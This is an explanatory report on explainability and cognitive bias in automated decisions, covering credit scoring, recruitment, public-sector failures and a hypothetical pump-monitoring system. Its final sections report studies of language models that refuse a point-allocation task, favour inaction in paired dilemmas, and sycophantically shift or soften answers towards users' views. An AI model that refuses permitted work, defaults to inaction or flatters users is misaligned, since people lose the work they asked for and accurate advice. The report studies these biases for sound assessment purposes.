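# Explainability and cognitive bias as risk factors in automated decisions by AI-based smart solutions

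## Automated decisions, explainability and cognitive bias

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes alone or largely determines through the output it gives a person. Banks, hospitals, employers, factories and public offices all make them. These decisions carry two risks that are easy to miss. The first is poor explainability, because often nobody can say why the system produced a particular output. The second is cognitive bias, meaning human errors of judgement, which can enter the decision through the people who built the system, the model itself, or the person responsible for checking the decision.

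In *Digital Innovations and Smart Solutions for Society and Economy*, Sikorski (2021) defines "Smart Digital Solutions" as IT products that can learn by themselves, make decisions and adapt their behaviour to a specific context. Such systems use AI to learn from data and adapt their decisions or recommendations with little or no human direction. Sikorski's examples include adaptive control systems in industry, diagnostic systems in health care and fraud detection in financial services. He lists the lack of explanations for specific decisions among the main doubts about these systems.

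The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, spent most of a year talking to employers about recruitment software. Its *Key findings* describe tools that score and rank CVs, grade interview transcripts, and predict personality types from how candidates speak on video. Some employers also filter applicants with a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects everyone who answers no. This automates a fixed rule that anybody can read, and the ICO does not count the result as a decision because the software evaluates nothing about the candidate.

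### Who decides

A hypothetical water utility has a system that monitors its pumps and assesses whether each one should keep running. The utility could connect the system to the pump switches and let it decide alone. It could let the system announce a shutdown and carry it out ten minutes later unless an engineer cancels. Or it could have the system recommend a shutdown and leave the decision to an engineer, with nothing happening until the engineer confirms or overrides the recommendation.

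An engineer in that position is the operator, the person who receives the system's output and can accept, change or reject it. Human oversight is broader and covers all the arrangements, including the override button, that let people understand, question, override or stop a system in use.

A system that only recommends can in practice behave just like one that decides alone, even though it formally leaves the most control with people. The clearest case comes from German consumer credit. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors or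 their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The CJEU's reasoning did not depend on whether SCHUFA's software learns from data, so the same reasoning applies to any score that people habitually follow.

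The CJEU argued, in part, that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would be both obliged and able to explain it to the applicant. The agency would not have to disclose the logic involved, because it had made no decision. The bank would have to disclose it, but generally does not have that information.

With SCHUFA the score was close to decisive by custom, whereas in recruitment the pressure to rely on scores comes from volume. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools merely supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. In practice the manager prioritises the greens, may review some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting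 them. In the ICO's view the system alone rejected the reds. One hiring round can therefore combine two of the arrangements, with a person assessing the successful candidates while the system alone rejects others. In another ICO example, around 10,000 people apply for 100 roles, so about 99% of the outcomes are rejections, the decisions to which the manager gives the least attention.

How common this is remains unclear. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations between March 2025 and January 2026 with over 30 employers who volunteered, and it concludes that "many" are likely relying on solely automated decisions. It was not an audit and gives no more precise estimate. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. This is consistent with the ICO's conclusion,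 though the survey comes from a vendor.

The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, whereas the CJEU looked at how closely the outcome follows the score. Having helped to configure the model does not meet the ICO's test, because that happens long before there is any candidate to decide about. The two tests could give different results for an operator who studies every case and agrees with a very good system 98 times in 100. That operator has real influence, but the outcomes almost always match the system's output. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove that the operator approves outputs without considering them. To find that out, an assessor has to look at what the operator does when the system is wrong.

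### What an explanation is for

Operators need to know something about a system's reasons to disagree with it on good grounds. The terminology is inconsistent. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates three terms by the question each one answers. Transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" the system reached its decision, and interpretability answers "why", including what the output means to the user.

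The invented utility would provide transparency by keeping a log showing that the system recommended stopping pump 14 at 03:10, with the sensor readings it used. It would provide explainability by describing how rising vibration pushed the pump's estimated risk of failure over a threshold. It would provide interpretability by telling the operator that this pattern usually means a worn bearing and that the pump may seize within days.

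The difference between "how" and "why" is small, and many people in the field use one word for both. In that broad sense, explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that a particular person can understand and use. "Interpretable" also describes a model that is simple enough for a person to follow directly from input to output, such as a small decision tree. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls such models "self-interpretable" because the model is its own explanation. For more complicated models, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards.

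Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for explainable AI. The first requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, and it sets no standard of quality. The second is that the intended audience must be able to understand the explanation, and the third is that the explanation must correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth is that a system should operate only within the limits of its design and its confidence. Phillips and colleagues call the third principle "explanation accuracy", but it is more commonly called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the model's output.

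An explanation's faithfulness is separate from whether the decision was right. Suppose the pump system correctly recommends a shutdown because of vibration, but the screen shows high temperature as the reason. The operator checks the temperature gauge, finds it normal, and overrides the warning, so the explanation does more harm than showing no reason would have.

There is also a trade-off between how understandable an explanation is and how faithful it is to the model. A full account of a complicated model may be accurate but useless to most readers, while a short one leaves things out. How much to leave out depends on who needs the explanation. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats the objectives of ten groups separately. Four of them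 matter most to someone assessing a system.

Developers need to debug the model and examine its training data, and they can tolerate long, technical explanations. An operator has one case and perhaps a few minutes, and needs reasons they can check against other evidence, such as a gauge or a patient's notes.

The affected person is the person the decision is about, such as a patient or a loan applicant. OQ asks typical questions when she wants to know what the agency holds about her and whether it is correct. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The pump example has no affected person in this sense because the decision is about a pump, even though households may lose their water.

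Auditors and regulators check whether the system meets stated requirements, so they need records of many decisions more than a good explanation of one. Where a person makes the final decision, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation* adds that organisations should consider explaining how the system's recommendation informed that decision, which an analysis of the model alone cannot show.

These needs can conflict, and whether a system is explainable depends on who the explanation is for. A table of model weights helps a developer but not an operator. An explanation that satisfies an applicant may reveal what the company regards as a trade secret, and Phillips and colleagues warn that several individually harmless explanations can expose proprietary details when combined.

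### Cognitive bias and the other kinds

People may misread even a faithful explanation. The annex on limitations in the 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification includes over-interpretation and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. This kind of bias differs from what most engineers mean by the word, and also from what lawyers mean by it.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev et al., 2022), a NIST report, provides the standard classification of AI bias into systemic, computational and human bias.

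- Systemic bias comes from the procedures and practices of institutions, when these favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It needs no conscious prejudice. People following the existing rules can be enough.
- Computational (or statistical) bias is systematic error in data or algorithms, often because the sample does not represent the population. Random error balances out on average and this does not.
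- Human bias is systematic error in human thought. It comes from mental shortcuts, which are often useful and sometimes mislead.

Cognitive bias, a systematic error in human judgement, falls into the human category. So does automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence, even correct evidence that contradicts it.

The utility could suffer from all of these biases. If its training records came mostly from new pumps, the model might underestimate the risk in old ones, which is computational bias. If the utility had always inspected wealthy districts first, under a rule nobody had questioned for decades, the resulting difference in service would be systemic bias. If an operator heard a pump grinding but left it running because the screen displayed "continue", that would be automation bias. One kind of bias can also lead to another. If the utility logged that pump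 as "sound, confirmed by operator" and trained its next model on the log, the operator's mistake would become an error in the training data.

Discrimination concerns how people are treated, whatever kind of bias lies behind it. According to Schwartz and colleagues, US courts generally recognise two forms. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. As a rule of thumb for disparate impact in employment, US agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

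The distinctions matter because each problem requires a different test. An assessor finds statistical bias by comparing outputs with the truth, disparate impact by comparing outcomes between groups, and cognitive bias only by watching people make decisions. A model can therefore pass every fairness test while its operator accepts its outputs without question.

Telling people about their cognitive biases is a weak remedy. Schwartz and colleagues point out that these biases are usually unconscious, and that greater awareness does not ensure control over them. They find the same biases in development teams' choices about which data to use, which model to build and whether the task needs AI at all. This weakens the case for the common plan of adding a human check at the end, since the checker is also biased.

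### The pump example in numbers

Each month, the invented utility's system recommends "shut down" or "continue" for each of 1,000 pumps, and an operator confirms or overrides every recommendation. In the month in question, 120 pumps are failing and 880 are sound. The figures are made up for illustration.

| | System recommends "shut down" | System recommends "continue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
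| Failing pumps | 100 (right) | 20 (wrong) | 120 |
| Sound pumps | 80 (wrong) | 800 (right) | 880 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The system is right 900 times in 1,000, or 90%, only slightly better than a rule of never stopping any pump, which would be right 880 times but miss every failure. The two recommendations also deserve very different amounts of trust. "Shut down" is right 100 times in 180, about 56%. "Continue" is right 800 times in 820, nearly 98%, but the 20 mistakes are failing pumps left running, and the operator has to pick them out from 800 correct recommendations that look the same.

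The operator can make two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, which can happen up to 100 times a month here. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right, which can happen up to 900 times a month. Appropriate reliance means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. Measuring it takes two separate rates, because a single figure can obscure how often each error occurs.

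Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. One operator confirms them all. Another overrides 100, of which 50 are wrong and 50 are right. Both operators make 900 correct decisions, but the first accepts every recommendation, while the second accepts 94% of the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones.

Even with both rates, the utility cannot tell which operator it should prefer. The first operator leaves 20 failing pumps running. The second leaves none running if the good overrides shut down all 20 of those pumps and the bad ones only shut down sound pumps. But if the good overrides only prevent needless shutdowns of sound pumps, and the bad ones cancel 50 correct warnings, the second operator leaves 70 failing pumps running.

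## Why ordinary software assessment misses these risks

Ordinary software assessment checks whether a program meets its specification. When a system learns its decision rule from data, nobody has specified that rule, so several of the usual checks no longer work. The assessment also tends to end at the program's output, so nobody examines what the operator does next. Sikorski adds that risk assessments in the IT business usually cover threats to a project's success and leave out threats from the finished product.

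### Checking a program that people wrote

Suppose the invented utility had bought a conventional program to monitor its pumps. An engineer writes a requirement, such as "shut down any pump whose vibration stays above 7 mm per second for ten minutes". A programmer codes this, and a colleague reviews the code against the requirement. Testers then use boundary-value testing, trying vibrations of 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, because programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a rule, such as writing "at least 7" instead of "above 7". If a pump later burns out without a warning, an engineer can replay its readings, find the line of code at fault and correct it.

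Civil aviation follows a strict version of this routine. Under its software standard, DO-178C, developers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and back. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines which of the standard's objectives a neural network could meet. A neural network computes its output from many numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit the training data.

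### What fails when the system learned its rule

People can state an overall requirement, for example that the system should catch 95% of failing pumps, but they cannot write down the detailed rule for doing so, which is often why they chose machine learning. Steimers and Schneider (2022) point out in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that the training data then have to supply the detail that a specification would otherwise contain. Suppose the utility's records mark every replaced pump as "failed", including sound pumps that engineers replaced as a precaution. The model will learn to predict replacements rather than failures, and this mistake will not appear in any written requirement.

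Security certification has the same problem. Evaluators test a list of claims about a product, such as which encryption key sizes it supports, one by one. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, argues that there is no such list for a learned component, and that nobody has settled what a developer should claim for a classifier or how an evaluator should check it.

Written requirements go wrong in conventional software too. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an old case in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. After a fault, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought this meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, and the reactor overheated. Still, the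 mistake was in a sentence that both groups could reread and correct.

Code review also misses these risks. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and a reviewer can confirm that it does so correctly, but the network's output for a particular pump depends on its weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match individual weights to functions, so reviewers cannot check the model for accuracy or consistency by reading it.

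Learned models can still be tested, but some of the usual methods don't work on them. Boundary-value tests require testers to know where the boundaries are, and the program to behave the same way everywhere between them. An engineer chose the 7 mm limit, so testers know where it is. In a learned model, the vibration that triggers a shutdown may depend on the pump's temperature, its age and dozens of other readings. Forty readings at ten levels each give 10^40 combinations, and testers have no written rule that would reduce them to a few representative ones.

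Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. In a conventional program, low coverage means the tests have missed some branch. A neural network has hardly any branches, so almost every input runs the same code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% coverage, which reveals almost nothing about how the network treats other inputs. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) gives another reason to distrust coverage: the model relearns its decision logic each time developers train it.

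Testers can instead run the model on pumps that were not in its training data and count its mistakes. This is how the utility would learn that its system is right 90% of the time. But that figure is a statistic about pumps like the ones in the test, and an operator cannot use it to identify which 20 of the 820 "continue" recommendations are wrong. Steimers and Schneider suggest using models that estimate their own uncertainty, so that a person can look at the doubtful cases. One such estimate is how far a case lies from the model's boundary between two answers. They warn that this distance means little where training data are scarce, so the estimate is least reliable for unusual pumps.

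The last step is tracing a fault to a line of code, which can be quick in conventional software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw, the company had validated its code months earlier and regarded the new file as mere data. Its checks had missed a serious risk, but engineers identified the flaw within hours. If a learned model misses a failing pump, an engineer can usually reproduce the output but will find no faulty line. Engineers usually respond by changing the training data and retraining the model, which may alter its recommendations for other pumps, so the testers have to start over.

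Ordinary assessment is still useful. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a neural network can meet every DO-178C objective at Level D, the second lowest of five levels, if its developers train it beforehand and it does not keep learning in flight. Planning, version control and quality assurance work much as they do for other software. But Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained model as a detailed software requirement, and the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at Level D, so nobody has to examine how the model decides. That may be acceptable where a failure would do little harm, but the resulting approval contains no evidence about the reasons for any output.

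Standards bodies are working on the gap. In 2022, Steimers and Schneider found no rules on how AI relates to functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with safety-related control systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) now offers guidance, including on using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. For example, the utility could keep a fixed vibration limit that stops a pump whatever the model recommends, and assess that limit as usual. A fuller specification was still a draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on one part of it. In aviation, *GURU* (2026) describes the joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development.

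### Complexity and opacity

Learned models are hard to review, and not only because they are large. The utility's billing program might have two million lines, and probably no one has read them all. But when a customer complains about a £900 bill, an engineer can rerun it with logging on to see which lines the program used, perhaps three thousand of them. The engineer traces the amount back through those lines and finds one that charges the daily rate twice if the meter reading falls on 29 February. The program is complex, but someone can trace each output to a rule and say why the rule is there.

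The code for the pump model may fit on a few pages, and an engineer can log every multiplication behind the recommendation for pump 14. The log might show that one weight had the value −0.0317. The weight has that value because it helped reduce the average error on the training pumps, and it need not correspond to worn bearings or anything else an engineer would recognise. The model is opaque in the sense that the engineer has full access to the computation and still can't give a reason for the recommendation.

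The distinction between complex and opaque systems does not exactly match the one between conventional and learned systems. A decision tree is learned from data, but anyone can follow one case along its branches. Steimers and Schneider warn, however, that real trees quickly become too complicated to understand as a whole. Conventional programs can have "heisenbugs", faults that disappear when an engineer attaches a debugger because the debugger changes the program's timing. Opacity also differs from secrecy. OQ could not examine SCHUFA's method because the company would not disclose it, regardless of whether its own staff could have explained it. To identify opacity, an assessor can ask whether a person with full access could give the reason for a single output.

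Opacity also disrupts how organisations normally check decisions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a company in which managers write rules, staff apply them, a risk department checks that they do, and auditors ask people why they decided as they did. If a machine generates the rules, managers may be unable to read them, and auditors may have no record of reasons they can understand. Managers' instructions also become less reliable, because managers have to state objectives far more precisely for a machine than for staff with common sense.

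### Two lists of AI risks

Assessors who find the ordinary checks inadequate may look for a list of risks specific to AI. Steimers and Schneider, who work at the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, compiled one from research literature, draft regulations and standards. Testing the list against fatal accidents showed that it omitted hardware, so they added it. The final list has eight sources of risk in two blocks.

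| Ethical aspects | Reliability and robustness |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Complexity of the task and its environment |
| Privacy | Transparency and explainability |
| Degree of automation and control | Security |
| | System hardware |
| | Technological maturity |

They place explainability among the sources of risk that directly affect safety. They accept that it may not be a main concern for functional safety, but they want every safety analysis to include a documented evaluation of it, partly because explainability helps investigators after a failure.

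Steimers and Schneider place the degree of automation and control in the ethical block, though they call the allocation open to discussion. They warn that a person who approves a system's decisions does not automatically reduce risk and may add to it, through slow reactions or a poor understanding of the situation. This is close to the problem of cognitive bias, though they do not develop it. If a company gives the ethical block to an ethics committee and the other to its engineers, the engineers will study the explanations and the committee will study the operator. Perhaps nobody will study how the explanations affect the operator.

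Sikorski took a broader view, with three catalogues for experts to use in workshops. They contain 36 kinds of damage, 38 triggers that could cause damage and 42 policies that could prevent it. The damages range from medical misdiagnosis to the disruption of markets. The triggers fall into five groups:

- system malfunction
- hacking and hijacking
- social manipulation
- business greed
- regulatory gaps

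Lack of explainability, transparency and traceability appears as a single trigger under system malfunction. The matching policy, to promote explainable and traceable algorithms, falls under business governance.

The catalogues have no entry for operators' cognitive bias. The nearest triggers are "inadequate supervision", which Sikorski lists as part of poor-quality AI, and learning that escapes human control. One policy would teach critical thinking to consumers who read fake news, but not to operators. A team that used the catalogues as a checklist could therefore assess the utility's system without asking whether its operators notice wrong recommendations.

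Adding the missing entry would help only partly. Sikorski collected the items from published sources, sorted them with sticky cards, and deliberately left out relations between them. That is reasonable for a first inventory, and he says the catalogues need regular updating. But a list of separate items leads a team to rate each risk separately, for instance by scoring it with FMEA, even though the two risks discussed here make each other worse.

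### How the two risks combine

Strauß (2021), in *Deep Automation Bias*, describes a hiring tool that gave applicants higher scores if they sat in front of a bookshelf. A recruiter who knew this would discount the score. If the tool is opaque and shows only the score, the recruiter needs another reason to doubt it, and one who tends to trust the tool, which is automation bias, won't look for one. Strauß also argues that an explanation is useless to people who cannot intervene, such as pilots whose autopilot keeps re-optimising the route faster than they can correct it.

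The combined effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the pump model is wrong in 10% of cases and that an operator working alone, without seeing the model's output, is wrong in 20%. An assessor might multiply the two rates and expect only 2% of cases to end in an error. For 1,000 pumps, the reasoning goes like this:

| | Operator alone is right | Operator alone is wrong | Total |
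|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Model is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Both are wrong in 20 cases, which gives the 2%. Radpour (2026) applies the same reasoning to laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%, 6% of hazards will be missed by both. Radpour uses this figure to argue that even a mediocre assistant can make a laboratory safer, but warns that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the AI.

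The calculation assumes that the model and the operator settle every disagreement correctly. In the table they disagree about 260 pumps, and the operator does not know which of them is right. This matters less for laboratory hazards, where people stop and check after a warning from either source and accept some false alarms. The utility cannot stop a pump every time the model or the operator flags a possible problem, because households would lose their water.

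Ordinary software assessment also assumes that the software and the person using it make their mistakes independently. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) adopts a version of this assumption and notes that it is common in research on people working with AI. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) doubted it in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. They showed that the chance of both missing a cancer is the product of the two error rates plus a covariance term, which is positive if the same X-rays tend to be hard for both.

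Suppose that 200 of the utility's 1,000 pumps are hard to judge. The model is wrong about 80 of the hard pumps and 20 of the rest. The operator, working alone, is wrong about 120 of the hard pumps and 80 of the rest. Even if neither sees the other's answer, both will be wrong about 48 hard pumps (80 × 120/200) and 2 easy ones (20 × 80/800). That makes 50 shared errors, or 5%, although the separate error rates are still 10% and 20%. The covariance accounts for the extra three percentage points.

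In practice, operators see the model's answer. If they accept 70% of the 100 wrong recommendations, 70 errors get through, which is 7% of all cases and three and a half times what the assessor expected. The 70% is hypothetical, and real rates vary widely with the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 61% of an AI's wrong suggestions on one set of hard questions, while the court-document reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes.

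Even 7% leaves out the right recommendations that operators override. Strigini and colleagues offer a second formula for cases in which the person sees the machine's output. It needs the operator's error rate when the machine is right and the rate when it is wrong:

overall error = (error rate when the model is right × 90%) + (error rate when the model is wrong × 10%)

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and operators correct 30 of those mistakes. If they also wrongly override 5% of the 900 right recommendations, they add 45 errors, and the error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. The human check increases the number of errors whenever operators override more than 30 right recommendations. Whether it also increases the harm depends on which errors they add and which they remove.

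People and machines have different weaknesses, so a human check can catch errors that the machine misses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, makes this case but concludes that an assessor has to measure whether a particular reviewer is independent of a particular machine. It also concludes that the way a company organises the review can easily destroy that independence. Shaw gives the example of a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room. Experienced operators used to notice a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around the plant, but they lost those signals in the control room. Similarly, an operator at the utility who sees only the model's screen has no other information to check a wrong recommendation against.

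### Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch benefits affair

Some of the worst known failures of automated decisions involved no machine learning, so some of these risks may not be specific to AI. In 2015 the Australian government introduced a system, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare. It compared welfare records with annual income from the tax office and assumed that people had earned that income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits from January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim.

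When officials had used data-matching before, a person reviewed selected discrepancies and gathered more evidence. As Caetano and colleagues recount, the new system sent a letter and raised a debt if the recipient did not reply. This was unlawful, and people already knew that the assumption of even earnings was often wrong. The government eventually agreed to repay over A$750 million and to cancel more than A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts. Finding the fault did not require an explanation method, because the rule can be stated in one sentence. Testing the code against its specification would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the specification itself.

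Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was conventional software with bugs that engineers could trace. From 1999 it showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. The Post Office treated the figures as reliable, demanded the missing money from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which defendants could rarely get. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The supplier kept records of known errors, but for years the people making the decisions believed the computer's figures over the people they accused.

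In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, based partly on nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The case combined opacity and bias, but it is difficult to say how much of the harm came from the model. Officials also chose families to investigate without it, and they often demanded repayment of the whole benefit over small mistakes, under a policy set by people.

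Excessive trust in computers, bad specifications, secrecy and the removal of human checks to save money all predate machine learning. Machine learning adds the risk that even full disclosure will not explain a decision. A court could order the Post Office to hand over its error records, and a lawyer could read the Robodebt rule and show that it was wrong. With an opaque learned model, even the developers may be unable to say why it flagged a particular family, and it may flag different families after retraining.

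An assessor should test how operators respond to wrong output from any system that people tend to follow, even one that applies a fixed formula. An opaque model takes more work, because someone has to produce an explanation for the operator and then check whether it is true.

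## Finding human biases in the system's own output

A recommendation can contain a human error of judgement before any operator sees it. People choose what a model should predict, label the examples it learns from and make the earlier decisions recorded in its data. They also decide which tests to run, so they may overlook the error.

### How misjudgement gets into a model

A model learns to predict a target, which often only approximates what its developers want. Developers of chat assistants want correct answers, but they commonly train on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer to hear that they are right. Bose (2026) notes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that earlier research traced models' tendency to agree with users to this kind of training. An assessor can ask the developers for cases in which the target differs from their aim, such as a pump in good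 condition that engineers replaced as a precaution.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites a finding by Itzhak and colleagues that instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests and good answers, gave some models cognitive biases they did not have before. An assessor can check labels, the answers that people attach to training examples, by having a second engineer relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. This finds careless labels, but not mistakes that both engineers make.

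Past decisions are harder to check, because they also determine which outcomes anyone records. The Dutch childcare benefits model learned from past cases, and officials only find mistakes in the files they open. Suppose the invented utility has 500 pumps by the harbour and 500 on the hill, and 50 pumps in each district have worn bearings. Inspectors remember a bad flood at the harbour, so they inspect 400 pumps there and 100 on the hill, chosen at random within each district. They find about 40 pumps with worn bearings at the harbour and 10 on the hill, and all the uninspected pumps are recorded as sound.

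A model trained on these records will learn that harbour pumps are four times as likely to have worn bearings. It will pass a test on records that the developers held back, because those have the same gap. The utility would have to inspect a random sample of pumps in both districts to find the error. The inspectors' original mistake is called the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

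Developers can miss biases in a system's output if they test mainly for what they expect. Bose asked a model to divide points between two groups of people, and it often refused. His software searched the replies for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model used curly ones, so the software logged the refusals as formatting failures. After he corrected the error, the refusals became the experiment's main finding, reaching 24% in one condition.

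A single overall score can also hide bias. In *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems*, Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) tested face recognition on photographs from the 1990s and measured 91.6% accuracy overall, but 95.1% for people born in the 1950s and 82.4% for those born in the 1980s. Accuracy was also lower for women than for men, which they attributed to the larger number of men in the database. This computational bias began with somebody's choice of data, and developers who looked only at the overall figure would have missed it.

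### Four biases in language models

Language models also pick up human judgement from their training text. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that ordinary patterns of wording carry people's habits of reasoning, and that models reproduce them. Four biases matter most when a model decides or advises.

- Anchoring means that a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number has nothing to do with the question.
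- Framing means that the same facts lead to different choices when the wording changes. Dentella and colleagues give the example of two treatments, one with 10% mortality and one with 90% survival. Most people prefer the second, although the two are equally good.
- Omission bias means judging harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing.
- Agreement with the user's stated view, which researchers call sycophancy, means that the answer moves towards what the user has said they believe.

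How much a number in the prompt shifts a model's estimate seems to depend on what else the model has to go on. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked several models 50 factual questions, each with a number that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. The number was actually the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. Jhang's index is 0 if the model gives the same estimate after both numbers, and 1 if its estimates differ by the same ratio as the numbers do. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.95. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored low, but a preliminary check suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew too many of the answers for this to be a fair test.

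Bose separated known from unknown quantities. On general-knowledge questions, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on a similar index. On invented quantities, such as figures for fictional commodities, it scored between 0.90 and 1.01, so it more or less repeated the number. People score about 0.49.

Kraishan used management scenarios, which have no answer to look up. Each scenario had a version with the irrelevant feature and one without, and seven models answered each version ten times on a fixed scale. All seven models' answers moved towards the irrelevant number, on average by 16% of the scale, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help, though most used little of the extra reasoning allowed. No model's training data covers pump 14, so the utility's questions are closer to Bose's invented quantities than to general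 knowledge. The utility can therefore learn little from a model's good score on factual questions.

The evidence on framing is less consistent. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which models showed framing effects comparable to people's. In Kraishan's experiment, wording shifted all seven models' responses in the opposite direction from people's, by about a third of the scale. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected them, but the experiment used only five framing scenarios and could not test this explanation. In Bose's test of gpt-oss-120B, the model's preference for the safe option differed by only 2 percentage points between the two wordings. The difference rose to 62 points when the prompt mentioned that this was a framing study. Testers who reveal the purpose of a test may therefore create the effect.

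To measure omission bias, researchers ask a model about the same choice twice, reversing what happens if nobody acts. The utility could ask its model whether to stop a running pump, and then whether to cancel an automatic shutdown of the same pump. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the pump running in the first case and lets it stop in the second, so it favours inaction regardless of the outcome.

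In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found stronger omission bias in the models. A second study with 490 people replicated this result and also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models paired questions about 218 moral dilemmas. The share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones of the same family, with Llama 3.1 falling from 49% to 11%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to produce a bias towards inaction. Gemini's low rate is misleading because it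 chose to act both times in 23% of the dilemmas, which is just as inconsistent.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of agreement with users. Eleven models judged 240 short moral stories, then judged them again after a line from the user was added. A control conversation left the line out, so that changes of answer that would have happened anyway could be subtracted. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion, and 5 points more often when the user only expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt, so comparing the two models on a single sycophancy score would mean comparing different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 showed no change with either line.

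A model can be sycophantic without reversing its answer. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models mostly softened disagreement into partial agreement when they replied to users, and rarely switched to full agreement. At the utility, a model might soften "shut down" to "keep an eye on it".

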